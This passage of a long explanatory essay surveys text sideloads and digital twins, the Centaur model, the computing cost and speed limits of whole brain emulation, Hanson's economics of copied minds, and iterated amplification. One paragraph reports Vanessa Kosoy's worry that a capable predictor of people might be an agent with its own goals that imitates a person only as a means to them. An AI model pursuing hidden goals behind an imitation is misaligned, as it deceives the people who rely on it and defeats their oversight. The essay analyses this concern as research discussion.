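These are one man's estimates, although he also showed samples to two friends. The score for facts is probably generous, because he tested the sideload on subjects such as kindergarten, school and university, and admits he knew which questions to expect and had already written down the answers. He thinks the files contain only about a tenth of the memories he could put into words. To test for insight, he asked the sideload for an interesting tweet. The results were mostly banal, which he confirmed by posting them and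 getting no response.

Turchin and Sitelew list 16 kinds of failure. Some are practical, such as safety filters that block talk of sex or politics, and prompts so long that a single answer could cost a dollar. The more revealing failures occur when the language model's general habits overpower the personal files:

- It made Turchin cruder and more aggressive than he is, probably because of stereotypes about his age and nationality, and invented memories to match.
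- Faced with a hard question, it dropped the role and answered as an AI assistant, using knowledge he doesn't have.
- It recited facts from the files like a search engine, when it should have used them to work out how he would behave.
- It simplified his personality.

The sideload could also be too perceptive. It once traced his interest in transhumanism to events in kindergarten, a connection he found convincing but had never made. Unlike a person searching his memory, a model can consult the whole file at once.

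The subject is also an imperfect judge. Turchin found that he soon became less able to tell what sounded like him, and he warns that people may start to talk like their own chatbots. Other researchers tested outside judges by fine-tuning GPT-3 on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work and asking people to pick out his real answers. Experts did better than chance, but ordinary readers did not. A sideload can therefore fool most people and still lack what a specialist would value in the original.

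### Interviews and surveys

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tested the idea on 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their life story and their views on society. The participants then filled in surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated the main measures, which showed how consistent each person's responses were over time. The current version of the study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 model to play each person.

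The main test was 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. The researchers removed questions that overlapped with the interview and withheld the answers the model had to predict.

| Basis for the prediction | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
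| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, using a smaller model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Much of the benefit came from a small amount of material. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only to 67.1%. The interviews contained direct answers to about one question in ten, even without the original question, and enough information to infer answers to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no boss.

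The models did much worse at predicting choices in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model given both interviews and surveys missed people's choices by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for the model given only demographic details. Predicting the group's average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, while the participants' own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. The games are the part of the study closest to real conduct, so this failure matters more for sideloading than it would for opinion research.

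*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui et al., 2025) presents a dataset for building digital twins of 2,058 Americans. Each person spent nearly two and a half hours answering 500 questions on personality, reasoning, money and other subjects, then answering some of them again. Their repeated answers matched their original ones 81.7% of the time, with partial credit for near misses on numerical questions. In a first test, the twins' answers matched the people's about 72% of the time on the same measure.

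Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), a larger group that included most of the same researchers, then invited the participants back. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* reports their 19 new studies, which had 164 outcomes and covered subjects such as hiring algorithms, online privacy and sharing misinformation. The researchers measured accuracy as 1 minus the gap between the person's answer and the twin's as a fraction of the scale's length. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between people's answers and those of their twins.

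| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Hundreds of personal answers made the model almost no more accurate than demographics alone, although they helped it tell people apart. Peng and colleagues mostly used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but switching to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro didn't improve the overall results. The digital twins' answers were closer to those the same model gave without any personal information than to those of the people they were supposed to copy.

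The twins were also too rational and knew too much. In a newly designed experiment, they didn't show people's tendency to stick with a default option, but they showed it strongly in a classic version that was probably in the language model's training data. Tests based on famous experiments can therefore mislead, because a twin can pass them by reproducing published results.

Park and colleagues checked for some of the same problems and got better results. With interviews and surveys, their simulations matched the real person on 73% of questions, while an impersonal version of the model matched on 64%. The newer model may explain part of the difference. The subject matter probably explains more, since the General Social Survey covers work, religion and family, which the interviews also explored, while Peng and colleagues asked about new subjects. The poor results on economic games fit this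 explanation. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), which covers twins built from socio-economic survey data, calls every twin a "lossy representation" and aims only for twins realistic enough to be useful.

### Predicting the average and predicting the person

A model can score well on such tests by predicting what most people do. Suppose 100 people answer a yes-or-no question and 80 say yes. One model predicts "yes" for everyone. Another predicts "no" for 20 people and "yes" for the rest, and is right about ten of the 20. Both models get 80 answers right, although only the second distinguishes between individuals.

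| | Correct predictions | People who said no and whom the model identified | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" for everyone | 80 of 100 | 0 of 20 | 0 |
| Picks out 20 people | 80 of 100 | 10 of 20 | 0.375 |

The two models are equally accurate, but only the second has learned anything about individuals.

Researchers often divide a model's accuracy by the person's own consistency, which makes the problem worse. An early version of the study by Park and colleagues became known for a score of 85% on this measure. With the current figures, predicting the most common answer for everyone would score 75%. A more informative scale would put the most common answer at zero and the person's own consistency at 100%. On that scale, models given demographic details score about 5%, those given interviews 50%, and those given interviews and surveys 67%. The last two are real successes at predicting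 individuals on familiar subjects.

For numerical answers, the same point follows from a short calculation. Suppose a model knows the average answer exactly. Let D be the spread (standard deviation) of people's answers around that average, E the spread of the model's predictions, and r the correlation between the two. The model's average squared error is then

D² + E² − 2rDE

Predicting the average for everyone makes E zero and the error D². The best E is rD, which reduces the error to D²(1 − r²). At a correlation of 0.2, roughly what Peng and colleagues found, that reduction is only 4%, and achieving it requires predictions that vary a fifth as much as people do. Predictions that varied as much as people do would be worse than predicting the average for everyone, unless r was above 0.5.

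This helps explain why twins tend to be too alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Staying close to the average keeps errors small, but a sideload that always does so is a poor substitute for someone valued for being unusual. An employer who wanted a copy of a particular engineer would be paying for the ways she differs from other engineers.

The twins weren't especially good at estimating averages either. Their average answer missed the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, so asking ten real people would have given a similarly good estimate.

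### Centaur

Choices in psychology experiments reveal things that people may not say about themselves. For *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) collected more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments and rewrote them as text. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict each choice from the instructions and the participant's earlier choices. Fine-tuning added parameters equal to 0.15% of those in the original model and took about five days on one processor. *Nature* later published the work as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025).

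The researchers scored the model, called Centaur, by the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the choice the person made. Centaur scored 0.44 for people it had not trained on, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for psychologists' specialised models. Those scores correspond to typical probabilities of 64%, 56% and 57%. Centaur also did well when the researchers changed a task's story from spaceships to magic carpets, added a third option to a gambling task, or tested it on logical reasoning, which they had left out of its training.

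Critics doubt that Centaur follows the tasks at all. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the instructions from four tasks, and Centaur still beat the specialised models on all of them. On two tasks it beat them even when it saw only the letters that people had pressed. Much of the information is apparently in patterns such as a habit of alternating between two keys. Liu and Ding also told Centaur always to answer J, and it continued to predict human choices. That result is weaker evidence, because Centaur is meant to predict what people press, and the record showed that they were not pressing J every time. Centaur did best with the original text, so it does make some use of context.

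A more serious problem appears when Centaur has to act alone. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) used a task with two options, one of which paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%. After 50 rounds the odds swapped. A crude model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right in most rounds, since people usually stay with an option for a while, but it will never switch when it plays by itself. Centaur predicted people's choices in this task better than Llama did, but when it played alone it adapted less well, and in some runs it never switched.

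Namazova and colleagues also found that, unlike people, Centaur did not explore more when it had more rounds left. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration in the same task, but they used different statistics, so the disagreement is not settled. On a card-sorting test outside its training, Centaur made far more errors than people. On other tests it has done implausibly well. Science (2025) reported that critics found it could recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman speed.

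How closely Centaur matches people can depend on wording. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that language models, including Centaur, did not consistently keep matching human answers after the researchers reworded moral scenarios. Centaur and Llama came closer to human answers than two older GPT models did.

Psych-101, the dataset behind Centaur, does not link a person's results across experiments, so a model trained on it learns how people in general behave. Even a perfect score on Psych-101 would therefore not make Centaur a sideload. *Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, 2026) fills this gap with data from 591 people who each did up to six of twelve tasks, including gambling, estimation and sharing money. Its model uses a person's choices in one task to predict their choices in another.

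When the two tasks were of different kinds, its error scores were 4 to 10% lower than Centaur's. Some of that gain came from training on these particular tasks. But the advantage depended on giving the model the right person's earlier choices, so some individual habits carry over from one task to another. The gains are small, and the tasks are much more alike than the parts of a real job are.

### When an imitator copies the process

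*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition. It says Centaur could fit almost any data with regular patterns, including data from imaginary people whose memories improved with time. A theory of the mind should rule such people out. Namazova and colleagues reply to this kind of objection with the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold. A sideload might be useful in the same way if it keeps working in new situations.

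*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives an example of the gap between behaviour and process. In a task with two successive choices, Centaur reproduces the pattern of people's mistakes, but it has no explicit mechanism for judging the first choice by where it is likely to lead. According to the standard theory, people do have such a mechanism.

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has asked whether a learner can represent a brain at all. She treats the learner as weighing hypotheses about what produces the behaviour, with simpler ones starting out as more likely. Such a learner can usually be expected to imitate the behaviour exactly only if the true process is among its hypotheses, a condition called realizability. In her view, today's networks don't meet this condition because they are too small to contain a brain. Centaur has about 70 billion parameters, while a brain has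 around a hundred trillion synapses. Even a network with as many parameters as the brain has synapses would have to match the brain so closely that its remaining errors look like random noise.

Larger networks may eventually meet the condition, but a brain takes so many bits to describe that it would start out as a very unlikely hypothesis. Bayes' rule shows how much evidence it would need to overtake a simpler rival:

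n × g > K₁ − K₂

Here n is the number of observed answers, and g is how many bits better, on average, the brain hypothesis predicts each answer than its rival does. K₁ and K₂ are the lengths in bits of the descriptions of the brain and its rival. If the brain took a billion more bits to describe and g were 0.1, the learner would need ten billion answers, about a thousand times as many as Psych-101 contains. If the rival predicted equally well in every recorded situation, g would be zero and no number of answers would be enough.

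Makers of sideloads can raise g by recording situations in which different processes lead to different behaviour. The swapped odds in the gambling task are one example, because only a process that learns from rewards will reliably switch. Brain recordings could also help, because two processes that lead to the same answer may involve different brain activity. A thousand more answers to familiar survey questions would help much less.

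Kosoy worries most about rival systems that predict people by reasoning about the world that shaped them. She argues that a system this sophisticated would probably be an agent with its own goals, imitating a person only as a means to them. She was replying to another participant's argument that existing language models seem to work the other way round, in that they can pursue goals because they imitate people who do. That participant also argued that it is much easier to get these models to solve a problem by imitating a human solver than to make them solve it in order to predict someone. Kosoy found it believable that the models of the time had not reached the point she feared, but she could not name a milestone that would mark it.

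### Where the ability comes from

Text sideloads already exist, but they get most of their ability from the language model, which supplies general knowledge and reasoning. The personal files add memories, tastes and a way of talking. Turchin and Sitelew found that the choice of model affected quality very strongly. With the same kind of files, the weakest models invented unrelated events or could not keep to the answer format.

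A text sideload could bring AGI forward only if the personal files let the underlying model do something it otherwise could not. Using a great researcher's unwritten judgement might be an example, but none of these studies tests for it. They measure survey answers and simple choices, and even there personal information helped least on new subjects and in games for real money. A language model could do an expert engineer's job while playing that engineer only if it could already do the engineering.

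On his project page, Turchin writes that a really good upload would be "AGI-complete" even if the language model running it was not. That would require a file about one person to make a weak model much more capable, and his own experience with weak models suggests the opposite. Good text sideloads will therefore probably arrive with advanced AI, not before it.

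## Running emulations faster and in many copies

An emulated engineer who thinks at ordinary speed adds only one engineer to the workforce. Emulation could transform the economy only if emulated people could run much faster than biological humans or in thousands of copies, and both depend on how much computing one brain takes. Text sideloads already take little computing to copy, because each needs only as much as its language model, while an upload has to compute the activity of the brain.

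### How much computing one brain needs

A brain simulation moves forward in small steps of time. If the computer updates every neuron and synapse at each step, the number of operations it performs per second of brain time is

C = f × (N × a + S × b)

Here f is the number of steps per second, N and S are the numbers of neurons and synapses, and a and b are the numbers of operations needed to update one neuron and one synapse. The values of a and b depend on how much biological detail an emulation needs, which nobody knows. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation therefore gave a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second.

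Zanichelli and colleagues work out two more specific scenarios. The simpler one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses whose effect rises and fades along a fixed curve. The more complex one uses Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with five compartments each, and synapses that temporarily weaken or strengthen with repeated use. With 10,000 steps per second, their published data imply these figures for the complex scenario:

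| | Number in a human brain | Operations per step, each | Operations per second, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 86 billion | 345 | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| Synapses | 170 trillion | 8 | 1.36 × 10¹⁹ |
| Total | | | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |

Synapses account for 98% of the computation, and they would account for most of it in the simpler scenario too. Each integrate-and-fire neuron takes only 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, or at most 3.4 × 10¹⁵ per second for the whole brain, whereas a single operation per synapse at each step would come to 1.7 × 10¹⁸ per second. Neither scenario includes long-term plasticity, so neither emulation could form lasting memories.

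AI hardware is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Zanichelli and colleagues compare their estimates with xAI's Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s that could in theory perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, one emulation would need about a seventh of the cluster. But the chips reach that speed only when multiplying large, dense tables of numbers, and a brain's connections are sparse and irregular. An H100's general-purpose circuits perform about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations per second, so an emulation running on them would need about 210,000 chips.

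Moving the data would be harder still. If each synapse takes up 16 bytes, reading all of them 10,000 times a second means moving 27 exabytes (27 million terabytes) per second. An H100 reads about three terabytes per second from its memory, so this would take nine million chips.

### Updating synapses only when a spike arrives

Most of that work is unnecessary. Neurons recorded in the human cortex and hippocampus typically average 0.5 to 4 spikes a second, so at nearly every step no spike arrives at a given synapse. Between spikes, the synapse's state decays along a known curve, so an event-driven simulation can wait for the next spike and then calculate the current state directly, using about 100 operations. At one spike per second, the synapses need 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, 800 times fewer than when they are updated at every step.

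The neurons still need updating at every step, so the total falls only about 44-fold, to 3.1 × 10¹⁷. Handling scattered spikes adds overhead that could limit the reduction to as little as tenfold. With 16-bit numbers, which roughly double a chip's speed, between 2,400 and 11,000 chips could still do the arithmetic.

Memory then becomes the tighter limit, because the computer has to store every synapse whether or not it is active. An emulation that learns also has to record each synapse's recent activity, which roughly doubles the storage. The total is about three to five petabytes, depending on the precision of the numbers (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so one emulation would fill 37,500 to 62,500 chips.

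More optimistic estimates range from 10,000 to 40,000 chips, with 20,000 as a central figure, and depend on compression. Twenty thousand chips hold 1.6 petabytes, or about nine bytes per synapse, while 10,000 hold fewer than five bytes per synapse. A unique address for each of 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, or almost five bytes, so 10,000 chips would have room for little more than the address of the neuron each synapse connects to. Shorter local addresses would help, but most of the saving would have to come from deleting the weakest 50 to 90% of synapses.

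Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still behaves correctly after such pruning. Every neuron would lose inputs, so the errors might not cancel out as rounding errors tend to.

Data traffic could also become a problem again. At one spike per second, event-driven synapses need about 11 petabytes per second. Chips may reach only 10 to 30% of their top speed when they read scattered data. If so, the traffic alone would occupy 12,000 to 36,000 chips, or three times as many if neurons fired three times a second.

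An independent estimate is similar. *A Low-latency Communication Design for Brain Simulations* (2022) describes a simulation of 10 billion neurons on 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the same type of chip as the H100) and predicts that a whole human brain would need tens of thousands.

The largest simulation so far avoided the memory problem in a way that an upload could not. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) ran 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The software generates synapses at random from a statistical description of the brain. Instead of storing each synapse, it can store the random generator's starting number and recreate the synapse whenever a spike has to pass through it. In a test on part of the brain, this method and a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8% of the original. A particular person's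 synapses are not random, so no short starting number would recreate them.

Feng and colleagues also left out plasticity, because they thought the biological evidence was too weak to set its parameters across a whole brain. Their program sustained 24 quadrillion operations per second, about 1% of the nodes' theoretical maximum, so counting operations alone badly underestimates the hardware a simulation needs.

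### What limits the speed

A computer cannot calculate many moments of brain activity at once, because each neuron's next step depends on the spikes it has just received. At s times real time, a step that covers 0.1 milliseconds of brain time must finish within

100 / s microseconds

Within each time step, each chip has to update its neurons and exchange spikes with the others. If 20,000 chips share the brain, each holds 4.3 million neurons, and updating them in the complex scenario takes about 11 microseconds. That would limit the emulation to nine times real time even if messages arrived instantly, and to about five times after allowing for messages and synapses. At 100 times real time, a step would last one microsecond, slightly less than a message takes to cross a single link in LineShine's network.

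Adding chips gives each one fewer neurons to simulate but does not make messages between them travel faster. *Real-time cortical simulations* (2018) reports that in networks small enough to run in real time, the time spent exchanging spikes depended mainly on latency, the delay before a message arrives, rather than on the amount of data.

The ceiling of five assumes that all the chips wait for one another at every step. It could be higher, because spikes in a real brain take time to travel. In the CerebroSim model the average delay was 76 steps, although the shortest was one. The software sends urgent spikes first and the rest while the processors are calculating, which increased overall performance by 59 to 262% compared with standard methods. Simpler neurons would also raise the ceiling, if they turn out to be accurate enough.

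Actual simulations at this scale have been much slower than real time. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) ran a model with integrate-and-fire neurons on 14,012 GPUs. It ran at 1/65 of real time when neurons fired seven times a second, and at 1/120, the figure people often quote, when they fired 30 times a second. The other two rows in the table come from Zanichelli and colleagues and *Digital Twin Brain* (2023).

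| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Times slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-scale cerebellum, K computer | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 578 |
| Compass, IBM Blue Gene/Q | 65 billion | 16 trillion | 388 |
| Lu and colleagues, 14,012 GPUs | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65–119 |

Lu and colleagues used one-millisecond steps, each of which took at least 65 milliseconds to compute. An emulation that used 0.1-millisecond steps and ran at five times real time would have to compute each step in 20 microseconds, over 3,000 times faster, with more than three times as many synapses. Their GPUs had only 16 gigabytes of memory each, and newer chips would close part of that gap.

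Computers can already simulate small circuits of neurons faster than the circuits run in a brain. Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021), in *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, did this for a full-scale local circuit of the cortex on one ordinary computing node. They wanted the speed to study learning, which takes hours or days, and developers of an emulation would need it for the same reason. At the speeds Lu and colleagues achieved, checking how a brain changes over a month would take between five and ten years.

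Hardware trends will increase emulation speed less than people might expect, because bandwidth is growing more slowly than processing power. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing power has tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold. Over a decade, those rates compound to 243-fold, 10-fold and 5-fold. Neuromorphic chips avoid some of the data traffic because they are event-driven, but Intel's Hala Point system holds 128 billion synapses, so emulating a human brain would need about 1,300 of these systems.

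### Could a cheaper program do the same work?

Copying every synapse may be a very inefficient way to reproduce what a person can do. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) compared four ways of estimating how much computation would be enough to match human performance by any method, and consulted more than 30 experts. He wrote in a summary for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy that 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough.

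That is 14,000 times less than the complex scenario. Part of the difference comes from updating idle synapses, and most of the rest comes from the detailed neuron model. Carlsmith estimated that ordinary signalling between neurons, together with learning, takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, and the figure for event-driven synapses above falls within that range.

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on work that suits it, so a program as efficient as Carlsmith considers possible might need one chip, or a few if it required more memory. His estimate does not include a method for finding such a program. Developers of emulations would probably try distillation, training a less compute-intensive network to imitate the emulation.

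An emulation would provide far better training data than a living brain. Developers could read every neuron's activity, pause the emulation, return it to an earlier state and ask it a different question. This would remove most of the data shortages that limit neural sideloads. If the brain divided neatly into regions, developers could train a small network on the signals entering and leaving each region, then test it as a replacement for that region inside the full emulation. Training on speech and behaviour alone would provide much less information per hour and require far longer runs.

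Distillation would probably work best for reproducing what a person does in the next few seconds, because an emulation can produce millions of short examples. Changes in a person's skills and opinions over a year are harder to capture. A 20,000-chip emulation running at five times real time would take 73 days to simulate one year, and at $2 per chip-hour the run would cost about $70 million. A hundred such runs would cost about $7 billion and still might not show how the person would respond to an unusual event.

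The distilled copy would also be a simulation rather than an emulation, so, like a text sideload, it might invent plausible answers when its training examples didn't cover a question. An employer might accept this if someone could test the copy on its intended job.

### The case for rapid growth through copying

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) that cheap copying would let uploads reproduce quickly, so wages would fall while total wealth rose. He also argued that because some people would be more willing than others to copy themselves, evolution would again shape human values, and most uploads would come to value life even when it was hard or short.

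His later book *The Age of Em* develops the idea in detail. An employer could train one emulation for a job and copy it a million times. Hanson expects that once such copies were cheap they would replace humans in most jobs, and that the world economy might then double every few weeks. He explained the effect on wages to Gizmodo, and in symbols his account is

w = h + T / n + e

The hourly wage w settles at h + T/n + e, where h is the hourly cost of running the hardware, T is the training cost per hour that a copy works, n is the number of copies, and e is the extra payment needed to persuade two productive emulations to compete for the job. If training takes as many hours as each copy later works, it doubles the cost of labour when there is one copy but adds only 0.1% when there are a thousand. With that many copies, the price of labour depends almost entirely on the price of computing.

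How fast the population of copies could grow depends on how soon each one earns enough to buy hardware for another:

t = K / (v − h)

Suppose an emulation ran at normal speed on a single chip that cost $30,000 to buy and $2 an hour to run. If its work were worth $200 an hour, it would pay for a second chip in just over six days. This makes Hanson's doubling time of a few weeks look much less strange. But wages would fall as the copies multiplied, and chip factories cannot double their output in a week, so growth would soon depend on how fast emulations could build factories.

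Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, described a faster route in 2008. A company that built the first emulations could copy its own best researchers and have the copies improve the emulation software, so that the same computers could run many more of them. If 10¹⁵ operations per second is enough for one emulation, better software could let the computers that ran one emulation run thousands, without new chips. The weak point of the argument is whether researchers could find that software quickly, starting with only a handful of slow copies.

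Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a broader version of the case in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021). More people produce more ideas, and ideas raise output, but for the past century or two richer societies have not used the extra output to have more children. With digital people, extra output could lead to a larger population again, because anyone with enough hardware could create more of them.

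Another economist, Bryan Caplan, doubts many of Hanson's details. On Econlib (2016) he pointed out that Hanson often reasons from how ordinary people behave, although employers would copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group, probably humble workaholics with little personal life. Emulations would then resemble obedient AI more than they resembled the rest of humanity. The objection affects Hanson's picture of emulated society more than his account of wages, which holds for any worker that employers can copy cheaply. Caplan calls the theory that population growth drives wages down to subsistence a "colossal failure" for biological people, but accepts that it would apply to minds that employers could copy like software.

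Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* reaches a similar conclusion about AI workers. In the short term, machines and buildings could become scarce compared with labour, although better technology might still keep human wages up. In the long run, land and energy would probably be the limits, since investment cannot create more of them.

### What an hour of emulated work would cost

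All of these arguments depend on copies being cheap, which they would not be on today's hardware. The forecast *AI 2027* projected a world stock of about 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. The table divides that stock among emulations of different sizes and prices the chips at $2 per chip-hour. The last column gives the highest speed at which the chips could update the neurons in the complex scenario, ignoring the time for synapses and messages.

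| Chips per emulation | Copies on all 40 million chips | Copies on 1% of them | Cost per person-hour at normal speed | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 40 | $20,000 | 4 times real time |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 20 | $40,000 | 9 times |
| 40,000 | 1,000 | 10 | $80,000 | 18 times |
| 62,500 | 640 | 6 | $125,000 | 27 times |

Running an emulation faster makes its work cheaper, because the same chips produce more person-hours. At five times real time, a 20,000-chip emulation costs $8,000 per person-hour. But updating the neurons for one hour of brain time takes about 2,300 chip-hours at any speed, so with this neuron model the cost cannot fall below about $4,600 per person-hour.

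A senior professional costs around $200 an hour, so the emulation at $8,000 would be 40 times as expensive. It would earn $1,000 an hour on hardware that rents for $40,000, so it could not pay for a copy of itself. If chip prices stayed the same and emulation costs fell in line with improvements in processing power, the emulation would cost the same as the professional in about seven years. If costs fell only as fast as memory bandwidth improves, this would take about 16 years.

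The number of copies is just as limiting. An emulation that ran at five times real time and never slept would do the work of 21 people with 40-hour weeks. Two thousand of them would use every AI chip in the world and replace about 42,000 employees.

AI labour is far cheaper than emulated labour. A 2,000-word memo is about 3,000 tokens, which cost between three and nine cents at $10 to $30 per million. Even if the model wrote a hundred times as much while working, the total would be under $10. An emulated person who took three hours over the memo would cost $24,000. The comparison is unfair where the person knows something the model does not, but there are few tasks for which anyone would choose the emulation on price. The 20,000 chips could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 instances of a large AI model, at 8 to 16 chips each.

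Distillation would reverse these conclusions if it worked. At one chip per person, 1% of the world's hardware would run 400,000 copies at $2 an hour each. The economic argument for emulation therefore depends mainly on whether developers could compress an emulation by a factor of thousands without losing the abilities that made the person worth copying.

### How much faster a project would go

A worker who thinks five times as fast does not finish a project five times as soon, because some of the time goes on things that thinking cannot hurry. Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to calculate the effect:

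overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the project that speeds up, and s is the factor by which that share speeds up. If 60% of a project is thinking (p = 0.6) and the emulation thinks five times as fast (s = 5), the project takes 0.4 + 0.6/5 = 0.52 of the original time, so it finishes about 1.9 times as fast. Even with infinitely fast thinking, the project would finish only 2.5 times as fast, because the other 40% would take as long as before.

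| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 5 times as fast | Thinking 100 times as fast | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 60% | 1.9 times | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 95% | 4.2 times | 16.8 times | 20 times |

A drug trial might belong near the top of the table and pure mathematics near the bottom. AI research falls somewhere in between, because researchers spend much of their time waiting for training runs. Emulations would also compete with those runs for chips.

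Gwern Branwen suspects that people who conclude from this that speed hardly matters picture an emulation as someone locked in a room where time runs faster. In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* he imagines using such a room, taken from the anime series *Dragon Ball Z*, in which a year passes for every day outside. He finds surprisingly few uses for it, because people inside cannot send an email, order a part or hear that they have made a mistake, and they age a year for every year of work.

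An emulation would have an internet connection and could use the outside world's power stations and factories. Without an ageing body, it could complete a dozen PhDs and still have its most productive years ahead. While waiting for an experiment, it could switch to another project or slow itself down to normal human speed.

The fast thinker in the example above is busy for only 0.12 of the 0.52, so it could handle about four such projects at once by switching between them. Each project would still finish only 1.9 times as fast, but an emulation that always had something to do would do five times as much thinking. This gain requires enough laboratories, machines or customers to keep several projects going.

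Branwen also argues that better tools would increase the demand for fast minds. As specialised software speeds up, the person using it accounts for a larger share of the time a task takes. Anything that could use the tools slightly better or faster than a human would then have a large advantage, even if it were worse than the tools at every specialised task. This is a good reason to expect pressure to replace slow human decisions, though not necessarily with emulations. An uncompressed emulation running at about five times human speed and costing thousands of dollars an hour would have to compete with AI systems that cost far less.

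## Amplifying emulations by delegation and modification

A thousand copies of an engineer can do a thousand ordinary jobs, but no copy working alone can solve a problem that the engineer cannot. Developers could try to overcome this limit by organising the copies to solve hard problems together, or by modifying each copy to make it more capable. Researchers have run many experiments on organisation, using language models in place of emulations. Modification remains theoretical because nobody has a human emulation to modify.

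### Iterated amplification

Paul Christiano's plan for organising copies is known as iterated amplification. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, apply it to a human expert, H, and a model, X, that learns to answer questions. One cycle has four steps:

1. H receives a question that is too hard to answer alone.
2. H asks X a series of easier subquestions and uses the replies to write an answer.
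3. X trains on the original question and H's answer until it can give similar answers in one go.
4. H now has a better assistant, and the cycle starts again.

In symbols,

X′ ≈ Amplify(H, X)

Amplify(H, X) is the team of H and several copies of X, and X′ is the next version of the model. Step 3 is distillation, because X′ learns to do alone what the whole team did.

At first X answers at random, so H has to work unaided and X learns only the simplest answers. H can then combine those to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns these answers too. If all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H, though it may reach its answers in a completely different way than the team would.

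Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. Copies of X could estimate each design's costs, usefulness and risks, and could divide those questions further, for instance into likely delays and the needs of particular groups of passengers. H would decide how much each consideration matters, and X would gradually learn those value judgements along with the facts. The copies don't have to work together efficiently, because X can learn from their combined work if ten of them do even slightly better than one.

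The experiments used five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points, and a hand-written program played the part of H. X learned almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, though it used about twice as much computation per question. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to divide a problem, while the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers. At five minutes each, 24,000 examples would take a person about a working year, and ten million would take more than 400 years. But the program already knew how to divide every problem, and Christiano and colleagues accept that the experiments do not show whether people can divide real ones.

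### Humans Consulting HCH

Christiano calls the ideal version of this process HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". As he defines it in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a man named Hugh answers questions with the help of a machine. The machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had access to the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end:

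HCH(Q) = Hugh's answer to Q when he can consult HCH

A reader of *Humans Consulting HCH* pointed out that this equation may have many solutions, some of them weird. For example, if Hugh always repeated whatever the machine told him, any answer would satisfy the equation. A tree of copies with a bottom level avoids the problem, because the copies at the bottom have to answer alone.

Real developers would have to replace Hugh with something that predicts what he would say. An upload of Hugh could do this, and so could a sideload, since each copy only has to answer a short question in writing. To save work, Christiano and colleagues similarly trained another model to imitate how H chose subquestions and combined the replies, and used it to produce X's training data. Christiano notes that a version of HCH built on a predictor can't be more capable than the predictor, and might well be less capable.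 An HCH built from a weak sideload would therefore be weak, however many copies it contained.

Delegation could also use davidad's uploads without plasticity, because each copy would work for only a few minutes and write down its conclusion. But a mathematician who spends months getting used to a new subject may not be able to pass that familiarity on in notes.

### An emulated person as a source of values

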